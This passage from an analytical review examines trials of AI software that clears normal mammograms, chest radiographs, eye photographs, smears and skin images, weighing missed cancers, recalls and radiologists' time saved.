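The number of reads fell by 63.6%. (Radiologists' time fell by less if the remaining mammograms take longer to read, which a later section covers.)

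### More cancers found and more women recalled

The researchers aimed to show that the AI strategy was noninferior, meaning not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the relative margin at 5% for both cancer detection and recall.

Detection was 15.2% higher with the AI strategy (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), so the strategy was superior as well as noninferior on this measure. Recall was also higher, by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and did not meet the test for noninferiority. The whole interval lies above the 5% margin, so more data would be unlikely to change that result. Some press coverage misreported it, including Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, which said the recall rate had achieved noninferiority. According to the trial's abstract, it had not.

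At the published rates, standard reading would lead to about 1,500 recalls and the AI strategy to about 1,720. The programme would recall roughly 220 more women to find 30 more cancers, and about 190 of those women would not have cancer. Finding 30 cancers in 220 recalls is close to the usual yield in Córdoba, which is why the share of recalls leading to a diagnosis stayed the same. Anyone who accepts the balance between cancers found and recalls of women without cancer under standard double reading should also accept the extra recalls.

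Ruling out mammograms cannot have caused the rise in recalls, since it can only prevent them. In the Norwegian comparison of software versions, about 41% of the recalls that found no cancer had scores of 1 to 7 under version 1.7. Rule-out probably spared some women in Córdoba an unnecessary recall too. If so, radiologists with AI support must have recalled even more women from the mammograms they still read than the totals show.

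With ordinary mammograms, the detection rate rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, which accounts for about 28 of the 30 extra cancers detected and nearly all the extra recalls. With tomosynthesis, neither rate changed much, though the number of reads still fell by 65.5%.

The extra cancers also included many of the less threatening kind. OncoDaily reports that the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond where they began. Those percentages fit an increase of 16 invasive cancers and 14 carcinomas in situ. Some carcinomas in situ never become invasive, and treating those does not benefit the women who have them. The AI strategy also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. This may reflect earlier diagnosis or the detection of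 some cancers that would never have caused harm, and the trial cannot distinguish between the two.

### Where the 252 cancers were

Between them, the two strategies found 252 cancers. Sorting them by whether the software had cleared the examination shows where the gains and losses came from:

| | Low-risk region (no reader) | Retained reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 19,917 | 11,384 | 31,301 |
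| Cancers found by both strategies | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| Cancers found only by standard reading | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Cancers found only by the AI strategy | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| All cancers found | 11 | 241 | 252 |

The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. Rule-out caused 11 of these misses, in examinations the software had cleared. That is about one in 1,800 cleared examinations, a net false omission rate of 0.06%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 3,600. Bernstein and colleagues calculated a similar rate, 0.07%, for Mirai at a threshold of 0.05.

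*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives ScreenPoint's expected rate for its low-risk category as 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations. AITIC found a higher rate, 0.55, but the expected rate is for a version of the score that runs from 1 to 98, so the two categories may not match exactly.

The other 13 cancers were in examinations that two radiologists had read with AI support. Automation bias might explain some of these misses, if the software had marked the wrong place or nothing, but the published counts are not enough to tell. Radiologists also often disagree without software. Bergan and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian study in which one of the two readers had passed 23% of the screen-detected cancers as normal.

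ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara against 54 missed without it, but leaves out the other 13 that the AI strategy missed. A fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours AI. The same page reports that, for 91% of the cancers the AI strategy missed (which fits 10 of the 11 in the low-risk region), only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, so these were evidently hard to see. A programme with single reading would probably have missed about half of those ten anyway, so rule-out there would have added nearer six missed cancers than 11.

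Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. Based on the published percentages, Transpara cleared about 9,150 of these examinations and 10,760 ordinary mammograms, so roughly one in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations had a cancer, compared with one in 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. If the true rates were equal, nine or more of the 11 cancers would be in tomosynthesis examinations less than 2% of the time. The rate for ordinary mammograms is in line with the Norwegian simulation, which also used two-dimensional images.

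Two explanations are likely, and both may be true. The software may be weaker on three-dimensional images, and radiologists may see more in them, so standard reading would find more cancers among the examinations the software cleared. Some newer evidence is more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in Norway, in which AI could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. In Córdoba, the 11 cancers that AI cleared were 5.6% of those that standard reading found. Even so, a hospital that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on a threshold validated on ordinary mammograms.

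### What rule-out itself contributed

All 54 of the additional cancers in AITIC came from the 11,384 retained reads, where radiologists could see Transpara's scores and marks. An examination the software had cleared could not add to the number of cancers found. On the retained examinations, the AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 187, a gain of 41. Ruling out the other examinations reduced that gain by 11, to a net gain of 30.

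If Córdoba had adopted rule-out alone, and radiologists had read the retained examinations as they did under the standard strategy, they would have found 187 cancers rather than 198, a fall of 5.6%. That exceeds the trial's 5% margin, so rule-out alone would have failed the noninferiority test for detection.

If the unit had instead given radiologists AI support for every examination and cleared none, it might have found up to 239 cancers, the 228 plus the 11. This is an upper limit because a radiologist who sees a low score may miss a subtle cancer they would otherwise have noticed. Finding all 239 would have taken another 39,834 reads, or about 3,600 for each additional cancer. AITIC shows that rule-out plus support is better than unaided double reading, but it had no group with support alone, so it doesn't show whether rule-out plus support is as good as support alone. A programme that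 already gives its radiologists AI support would need that comparison before it cleared any examinations.

The Córdoba trial provides some evidence about r, the share of previously missed cancers that radiologists newly find among retained reads. Bernstein and colleagues could only guess at this value. In the trial, the gain of 41 was nearly four times the loss of 11. But r was meant to capture the effect of a smaller caseload with a higher proportion of cancers, and the Córdoba radiologists also had the software's marks, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

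Experience may have helped too. The same unit had used AI to support double reading between March 2021 and March 2022 (*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, 2023), so the software was familiar when AITIC began. AITIC tested one product at one unit, and its authors include Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz, who led the 2019 simulation that ScreenPoint staff worked on. ScreenPoint states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers rule-out.

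### Why the trial could not count interval cancers

Interval cancers are the usual test of whether a screening method misses anything important. A paired trial can't use them to compare its two strategies, because each woman receives both.

Standard reading found the cancers of the 11 women whose cancers Transpara had cleared. If the programme had used only the AI strategy, these women would have received normal results, and their cancers might have turned up as lumps a year later, at the next screen, or never. The trial can't show which, because the cancers were diagnosed at screening. Nor can it show what would have happened under standard reading alone to the 54 women whose cancers only the AI strategy found. Any interval cancer that appears among the 31,301 women is one that both strategies missed, so it counts equally against each.

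Follow-up in Córdoba could still show how often cancer appears after a low score. If the rates resemble those in the two Norwegian studies, about 15 to 18 interval cancers would follow the 19,917 cleared examinations, in addition to the 11 cancers that standard reading found. Rule-out would not have caused these misses, since two radiologists had also missed the cancers, but the total would rise to roughly one cancer for every 700 women with a low score.

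### The Swedish trial, with at least one reader

To compare interval cancers, researchers have to assign different women to different strategies. In Sweden, the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports on the trial.

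MASAI used AI more cautiously than AITIC. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI risk score determined whether a second did. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 44% fewer reads and 29% more cancers found at screening.

After two years, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a noninferiority margin of 20%, which the trial narrowly met because the upper limit was below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University reported the counts accurately in its announcement, which leads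 with fewer missed cancers, but claimed more than the statistics can support.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds, with 75 invasive cancers against 89 in the comparison group, and 38 larger cancers against 48. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive and did not formally test them.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures imply that screening detected about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of about 76. But only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the following two years, and even at the favourable end of the confidence interval the drop would be about 33. So most of the additional cancers would not have appeared before the next screen. Some were presumably slow-growing tumours that the next round would have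 caught, and others might never have caused problems. The number of cancers found in the next round could help distinguish the two, since earlier diagnosis should leave fewer to find.

The same caution applies to Córdoba, where the extra cancers also came from AI-supported reading and nearly half of the net increase was carcinoma in situ. Finding 30 more cancers at screening does not mean that 30 fewer women had a missed cancer. The loss of 11 is similarly ambiguous, because some of those cancers might also have been found at the next screen without harm from the delay.

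MASAI cannot show that rule-out is safe, because a radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms too. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* quotes first author Jessie Gommers as saying the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The number of cancers that single readers found in low-scoring mammograms would help estimate how many a programme would miss without those readers, but the trial's abstract does not divide the cancers by score. A later section covers some evidence from the German PRAIM study on what a reader adds. MASAI was also limited to one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

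### The British trial

A much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is now under way in the United Kingdom. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced that it would include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. The health service began inviting women in November 2026, starting in Cambridge, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*.

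The official registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and describes three groups of equal size. Each clinic day is assigned at random to one of them:

- In the control group, two people read each mammogram, as now.
- Where AI acts as the second reader, one person reads the mammogram and the software then looks for cancers that he or she might have missed.
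- Where AI sorts the mammograms, it labels each one as having a low or high likelihood of cancer before anyone reads it. One person reads the low ones and two read the high ones, and all of them know the label.

Disagreements about recall go to arbitration, as does any mammogram in the sorting group with a very high score. EDITH therefore tests both AI as a second reader and a scheme much like MASAI's, but it does not test automatic reporting of mammograms as normal. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* quotes Peter Johnson, the NHS's national clinical director for cancer, promising that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

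EDITH should show much more than AITIC could about whether results carry over from one product or hospital to another. Each centre will use one approved AI tool, allocated at random. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will compare the participating companies' systems on the same mammograms. They will also analyse results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status.

Its researchers will accept at most two additional recalls per 1,000 women, and the AI strategy in Córdoba produced about seven. They regard one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, which is almost exactly what Córdoba achieved.

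Automation bias could also do real damage in the sorting group, where one person reads a mammogram knowing that the software has called it low-risk. In the second-reader group, the person reads before the software does. The researchers plan to measure readers' behaviour, including how performance varies with batch length and time spent on the task. The main analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled, and an analysis of interval cancers will follow once three years have passed. The registry lists recruitment until November 2028, so the interval-cancer results cannot be complete before late 2031.

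## Does it work for chest radiographs and other tests?

The trials so far all concern mammograms, where the reader looks for one disease and a biopsy can usually confirm whether it is present. Automating the reading of chest X-rays could save far more work. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) say that chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Machines have also issued normal results for cervical smears, photographs of the eye and images of moles, in one case since the 1990s.

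### Why chest radiographs are harder to clear

A chest radiograph may show a tumour, pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or a misplaced tube. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes software that estimates a probability for each of 85 findings and takes the highest, after rescaling, as the score for the whole image. If the software is poor at detecting one of the 85, a patient with that condition can score below the threshold, however good the software is at detecting the other 84.

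No single test confirms what a chest radiograph shows, so most studies compare the software with a radiologist's opinion, and radiologists disagree. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), specialist chest radiologists relabeled radiographs from four Danish hospitals. The original hospital reports had noted an abnormality in only 72.3% of the radiographs that the specialists considered abnormal. Some of the omissions were errors, but a radiologist may also deliberately leave a harmless finding out of a report.

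A patient can be ill even when everyone agrees that the radiograph is normal. Chest X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, which describes a trial of software that moved suspicious radiographs up the queue. The trial paper, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, covers 93,326 radiographs from five NHS trusts. Prioritising the suspicious ones did not speed up diagnosis. When the software and the radiologist both missed a cancer, patients waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the radiograph shows. A radiologist who reads this history in the referral can recommend the scan, but software that is given only the image cannot.

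"Normal" also has no agreed meaning. Nash and colleagues point out that a normal radiograph for a healthy young adult differs from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, and that doctors expect to see changes after recent surgery. Plesner and colleagues used a strict definition, under which even an old scar or an unusual rib counted as abnormal, and 28% of their radiographs were normal. Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, asked whether a radiograph showed anything a doctor would need to act on. Among their American outpatients, 70.7% of radiographs showed nothing that needed action. The two studies differed in their patients as well as their definitions, but a hospital comparing two products needs to know which definition each developer used.

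### The silent trial at five NHS sites

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, describe a silent trial, in which software analyses live examinations but nobody sees or acts on its output. They ran the commercial system Annalise CXR Enterprise for 12 months on 63,083 adult chest radiographs at five NHS hospital sites. It classified 50,661 as abnormal and 12,422 (20%) as normal.

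The researchers looked for errors by comparing each classification with the radiologist's report. There were 63,083 reports, too many to reread by hand, so they used language-processing software to sort them into normal and abnormal. The AI system and the report both classified the radiograph as normal in 18.5% of cases, or about 11,670. That leaves roughly 750 radiographs that the AI system classified as normal but the report apparently did not.

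In 412 of these cases there was no real disagreement, because the language software had misread the report. Experts judged that 31 of the remaining 340 or so were clinically significant misses. Most involved subtle or overlapping lesions. A chest radiograph flattens the chest into one picture, so the ribs, heart and blood vessels can hide a small tumour behind or in front of them.

The abstract gives the miss rate as 0.05% (one in 2,000), which is 31 out of all 63,083 radiographs. But the AI system passed 50,661 of those to radiologists, so automatic rule-out could not have caused a miss in them. For the patients who would have received an automatic normal report, the rate is 31 out of 12,422, or 0.25% (one in 400). With only 31 misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 280 and one in 590.

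Using all radiographs as the denominator also makes software look safer than it is when it clears very few. If the system had cleared only 1,000 radiographs and made the same 31 errors, the published rate would still have been 0.05%, although one in 32 of the cleared patients would have had a significant finding.

The same problem affects other studies. Mansoor and colleagues report significant misses in 0.06% of cases, again out of everyone. At a meeting in 2024, researchers from Birmingham presented results for a rival product called ChestLink, which AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* summarises. They used the cleared radiographs as the denominator. Calculating both rates for all three studies makes them easier to compare:

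| | Storey and colleagues, UK | Mansoor and colleagues, US | ChestLink in Birmingham, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 63,083 | 14,057 | 82,761 |
| Classified as normal by AI | 12,422 (20%) | about 2,900 (21%) | about 10,000 (12%) |
| Clinically significant misses | 31 | about 8 | 15 |
| Share of all radiographs | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Share of those classified as normal | 0.25% | about 0.3% | 0.15% |

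The bottom row ranges from about one in 340 to one in 650. Different people decided what was significant in each study, so the ranking of the products means little. (Siemens Healthineers, which built the American system, also employed most of the researchers who tested it.)

An earlier preprint on patients referred by general practitioners, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), reports 36 errors, or 0.77% of all the radiographs. The software classified only 20% of the radiographs as normal, so the error rate among those was nearly 4%. The auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant.

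The 31 misses in Storey's trial are findings that a radiologist had reported and the AI system had not, so the 0.25% is close to a net false omission rate. The language software mislabelled 412 normal reports as abnormal, so it probably also mislabelled some abnormal reports as normal. The experts reviewed only disagreements, so they would not have seen a case in which the AI system missed a tumour and the software labelled the radiologist's report of it as normal. Rereading a random sample of the 11,670 agreed normals would show how often that happened.

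Storey and colleagues suggest that hospitals could move radiographs the AI classifies as normal down the reporting queue. This is a more modest use than automatic reporting, because a radiologist would still read the 31 patients' radiographs, only later.

These figures are hard to compare directly with human error because, as with Mirai on mammograms, the software's rate covers only the images that were easiest for it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a check of 25,104 radiographs that radiologists had already reported. AI software flagged possible discrepancies in 5,289, and after two rounds of human review the hospitals confirmed 35 relevant misses, 25 of them lung nodules. That is 0.14% of all the radiographs, between Storey's 0.05% and the 0.25%. The check could find only the misses that its own software had flagged.

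### How serious the misses are

In a 2023 Danish study, Plesner and colleagues compared the errors of ChestLink, an AI tool, with those of radiologists on chest radiographs from 1,529 patients. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal radiographs (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with critical findings (99.8%). The hospital reports had caught 93.5% of the critical ones.

That sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because ChestLink flagged 91% of the radiographs, and software that flags nearly everything will miss very little. It classified only 130 as normal, of which 120 were normal by the strict definition. Those 120 made up 28% of the normal radiographs and 7.8% of all radiographs. Among outpatients, the share of all radiographs rose to 11.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023).

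The ten errors were mostly trivial. The examples RSNA shows include an extra rib in the neck and slight wear in the spine. The one critical miss was in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, whose radiograph showed very faint signs of pneumonia. The radiologist had also called the radiograph normal, and a CT scan five hours later revealed the infection. His doctors evidently acted on his symptoms despite the report. That is some reassurance about automatic reports in a hospital, where a doctor is already looking after the patient.

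The second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, appeared in 2024 and used Annalise's software on 1,961 patients with a median age of 72. It replaced the strict definition of normal with "unremarkable", which allows a list of minor findings. The researchers wanted to know whether AI makes worse mistakes than radiologists do, so they set the software's threshold to give it the same sensitivity as the hospital reports, 87.2%. Each then missed 158 abnormal radiographs. A chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing who had made it:

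| Severity of the missed finding | AI | Hospital reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: the radiologist would phone the doctor, check the notes or call for follow-up imaging | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant: someone should act on it | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant: worth mentioning, but no action needed | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

At equal sensitivity, the software made almost twice as many critical errors as the radiologists (2.2% of abnormal radiographs against 1.1%). HealthDay's *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (2024) also reports this. The difference in the middle row could easily be due to chance. Louis Plesner, the lead author, thinks radiologists' mistakes are less serious because they interpret an image in light of the patient's condition. For example, a radiologist looking for the cause of a fever may overlook a harmless scar.

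Software that only matches a radiologist's sensitivity would therefore lower the standard of care. In this study, the software needed a sensitivity of about 95%, rather than 87%, to make as few critical misses as the radiologists. At 98% sensitivity, it correctly cleared 52.7% of the unremarkable radiographs, or about 20% of all radiographs, and made fewer critical errors than the radiologists' reports contained. At 99.9%, it cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable radiographs.

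The press release includes two critical findings that the software missed at the 98% setting but caught at 99%. One was a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and the other was a central line (a tube into a large vein) that may have entered the wrong vessel. The researchers estimate that the 99% setting would clear 47% of unremarkable radiographs instead of 53%, a modest reduction that seems well worth accepting.

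### ChestLink in live use

All of these results come from old images or from AI that ran in the background without affecting care. In 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, became the first AI system to gain European certification for reporting normal chest radiographs without a radiologist. If any system had a record of automatic chest reporting in practice, it would most likely be ChestLink. A later section covers its legal status.

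Most published accounts describe hospitals that still keep a radiologist involved. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* covers Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, where staff began working with the company in 2018. They first tried to have AI write complete reports, but found it too difficult to take the clinical context into account, so they settled on separating normal radiographs from abnormal ones. Tests on about 20,000 radiographs suggested that ChestLink could report 15% to 20% as normal, with a sensitivity of 99.9%. A physician in Leiden still validates every result. The hospital is considering a slightly lower sensitivity to clear more radiographs, but it should be wary of this given the Danish findings on severity.

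In Norway, the Vestre Viken health trust launched a pilot in June 2025 in which ChestLink drafts normal reports for radiologists to review. Oxipit (2025) quotes the trust's implementation leader, who hopes to drop the review once the trust has documented that the software is safe.

The Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania may come closest to automatic reporting. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that the clinic uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, so that healthy people can go home quickly. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest radiographs a year, not all of them for check-ups. No results on missed disease seem to have been published since.

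The advertised sensitivity of 99.9% may also be too high. In Birmingham, clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 of the radiographs that ChestLink classified as normal. If all of the roughly 45,700 radiographs that clinicians had not reported as normal were abnormal, ChestLink's sensitivity was about 99.1%, the same as in the first Danish study. Some of the 426 were probably labelling errors, since the Birmingham researchers also used language software to classify reports. Oxipit (2022) claims a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no critical misses in a test on 10,000 primary-care radiographs from Oulu, Finland.

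The medical software company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* offers a version that signs off normal radiographs without a radiologist, and recommends it for hospitals that already use the software with a radiologist. In November 2026, Sectra (2026) was still only planning to seek American clearance for some of its AI applications. No published study appears to have followed patients who received a ChestLink report that no clinician had read, so the evidence for the product's accuracy in practice comes from tests in which somebody else's report was always available.

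*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes an intermediate approach at a polyclinic in Singapore. Since January 2025, when the AI classifies a radiograph as normal, doctors there have been able to look at it themselves and treat the patient straight away, with a radiologist's report following by the next day. This limits any miss to about a day but doesn't reduce the radiologist's work.

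### Cervical smears

Laboratories have much longer experience with cervical smears, which a technician examines under a microscope for abnormal cells. The FDA approved the AutoPap Primary Screening System for this work in 1998. AutoPap ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal, and a laboratory could file up to 25% of them under "no further review", which meant no person ever looked at them. The system also selected at least 15% of slides, from those it ranked as more suspicious, for a required second human check. This check was aimed at human errors and did not cover the slides the machine had cleared.

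*MAVARIC* (Kitchener et al., 2011) tested a later version, FocalPoint, in a trial that compared automated with manual reading of 73,266 samples in Manchester. If laboratories had used FocalPoint's "no further review" category only for routine screening samples, they would have missed less than 1% of the women with moderate or severe precancerous changes.

Results were worse for the slides that people read with the machine's help. The machine chose a few areas of each slide for the technician to examine, and the technician looked at the rest only if something in those areas seemed wrong. Automation-assisted reading as a whole was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, in relative terms. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing it, but thought "no further review" deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time. In the Córdoba trial, by contrast, the gains came from assisted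 reading and the losses from rule-out. The Manchester system narrowed what the technician looked at, whereas Transpara added marks to a mammogram that the radiologist still read in full.

By 2026 the question had largely stopped mattering in countries that had changed the test. England finished moving to HPV testing in 2019. A laboratory now tests each sample for the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers, and examines the cells only if the result is positive. Few samples of the easy kind that FocalPoint used to clear are now examined under a microscope. Most women get a normal result from a laboratory analyser without anyone looking at their cells. This causes little controversy, probably because large trials have shown that a negative HPV test predicts a woman's risk better than a negative smear does.

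### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can cause retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and lead to blindness, so people with diabetes have regular photographs taken of the back of the eye. Since about 2011, Scotland's screening programme has used software called iGradingM to check whether the photographs are clear enough to judge and whether they show any retinopathy. If they are clear and show none, the patient goes back to routine screening, and human graders look at all the other photographs.

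Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, tested a possible replacement for iGradingM on eleven years of Scottish images, covering about 950,000 screening episodes. Their software would have cleared 56.2% of episodes, more than iGradingM clears at the same sensitivity, and left the rest for human graders. It found 89.2% of all retinopathy but 98.5% of the cases serious enough to refer to a specialist. It missed 348 referable cases, about one in every 1,500 episodes it cleared.

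Most of its misses were therefore mild disease, which needs no treatment and which the next photograph will probably catch. Since 2021, Scotland has screened its lowest-risk patients every two years instead of every year, so they wait longer for that photograph. Some of the reference grades after 2011 presumably came from iGradingM, so the count of misses may not include disease that both systems missed. Fleming and colleagues also compared their software with iGradingM and human graders, using shared sets of images that the programme's graders assess for quality assurance. At the same sensitivity, the new software raised fewer false alarms than either.

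Family doctors in the United States use autonomous software to read eye photographs that no specialist would otherwise see. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which tells the doctor either to refer the patient or to repeat the test in 12 months. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported usable results from 819 patients in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The software caught 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy. It gave a negative result to 581 patients (71%), of whom 25, or one in 23, had more than mild retinopathy.

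A false omission rate of 4.3% would be unacceptable in breast screening, but IDx-DR doesn't replace a specialist's read as Transpara did in Córdoba. Many Americans with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative is often no test at all, which would have missed all 198 cases. This argument for accepting the error rate is weaker for patients who would have seen an eye doctor but don't because of a negative result.

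The FDA's conditions for this kind of software focus on pre-sale evidence, operator training and clear labelling. They don't require clinics to have a specialist reread a sample of negative results. At least two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, have since gained FDA clearance, but use has grown slowly. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, counted about 15,000 claims for AI eye tests between 2018 and mid-2023, though more than 35 million people in the US have diabetes.

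### Skin lesions

In England, family doctors send patients with a suspicious mole or patch of skin to an urgent cancer clinic, and most of these patients do not have cancer. Several NHS hospitals use DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, to assess magnified photographs of the lesion. If DERM classes it as benign, the patient may not need to see a dermatologist.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) followed the use of DERM at two hospitals, which saw 14,500 cases between July 2021 and October 2022. DERM identified 15% to 31% of cases as suitable for discharge, depending on the hospital and software version. Among lesions with a confirmed outcome, it missed between 2.4% and 4.0% of the skin cancers. A dermatologist then still checked the cases it would have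 discharged, but some hospitals have since dropped this check.

In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. NICE thought the software might roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that dermatologists have to see, but wanted better data on people with black or brown skin.

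Without the second check, missed cancers are hard to count, because doctors don't remove lesions that the software classifies as benign, so pathologists never examine them. To count them, a hospital would have to search cancer registries for its discharged patients or ask dermatologists to review a random sample of those patients.

### Which tests suit automatic normal results

The tests differ in what a normal result has to exclude, and in how soon an error would come to light:

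| Test | What a normal result excludes | When an error would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | One disease | At the next screen, or earlier if a lump appears |
| Cervical smear | One disease and its early stages | At the next screen, usually years before cancer develops |
| Diabetic eye photograph | One disease, in several grades | At the next photograph, in one or two years |
| Image of a skin lesion | Cancer in one lesion | When the patient notices a change and returns |
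| Chest radiograph | Dozens of conditions | When the patient gets worse or has another scan |

Automation is easier to defend in the eye and cervical examples than for chest radiographs, mainly because those diseases progress slowly and the patients will be tested again. A woman whose precancerous cells are missed will probably have another test before they become dangerous. A patient with a collapsed lung can't wait that long, and most people who have a chest radiograph have no appointment for another.

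It also helps if everyone has the test for the same reason. Scottish eye screening checks only whether diabetes has damaged the retina, and a grader can determine this from the photographs alone. Doctors order chest radiographs for many reasons, so a correct description of the image may still not answer the doctor's question. The Scottish software can also send blurred photographs to a person instead of grading them, which keeps poor images out of the low-risk region.

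The acceptable number of misses also depends on the existing standard of care, just as a backlog can justify a higher threshold for mammograms. A rural American clinic with no eye doctor can accept more misses than a hospital where a specialist would have read the image the same day. If the clinic later gains an eye doctor, it should reconsider how many misses it accepts.

The case for automatic chest reports is probably strongest in check-ups of healthy adults. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* says that between 1% and 20% of preventive radiographs show any disease, compared with 72% in the first Danish study. People at check-ups are all examined for much the same reason, few have tubes or recent operations, and some will return for another check-up. The case is weakest for hospital inpatients, because so many of their radiographs are abnormal that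 the software would save little work, and because a missed finding could harm them within hours.

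## How much work does automation save?

In the Córdoba trial, Transpara cut the number of reads by 63.6%. Reading time probably fell by less, because the reads that software removes are probably the quickest ones. The saving in staff time across the whole service would be much smaller, because radiologists who work in breast screening spend most of their week on other things. The unit would therefore still need far more than a third of its radiologists.

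### Radiologists' time in Norway

Hovda and colleagues estimated how much time AI could save across BreastScreen Norway. They asked all 16 breast centres how many radiologist posts they had in 2024, and took reading times from the screening database. The centres had 70.7 full-time posts and screened about 247,000 women. The researchers excluded reading times above ten minutes, which probably reflected interruptions or a forgotten log-out. The remaining reads took a mean of 41 seconds and a median of 25 seconds.

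They rounded this up to one minute to avoid understating the work. They also allowed 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for each examination discussed at a consensus meeting and 60 minutes for each woman recalled. A person-year in the study is 180 working days of seven hours.

| Work | Person-years in 2024 | Share of all radiologist posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading screening mammograms | 6.5 | 9% |
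| Consensus meetings | 2.9 | 4% |
| Assessing recalled women | 6.2 | 9% |
| Everything else | 55.0 | 78% |

If AI replaced one of the two readers, the time radiologists spend reading would fall from 6.5 person-years to 3.3. They would do half as many reads, but their total work would fall by only 4.5%, or about one day a week at the average centre. Even if software read every mammogram alone, the reduction in reading would save at most 9% of the radiologists' time, because they also have other duties, such as examining women with symptoms.

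These figures are rough. Some of the posts were vacant, so reading may take up a larger share of radiologists' actual working time. But if each read took 30 seconds and the working year were longer, all the reading in Norway would take only about three person-years.

### Why time falls by less than reads

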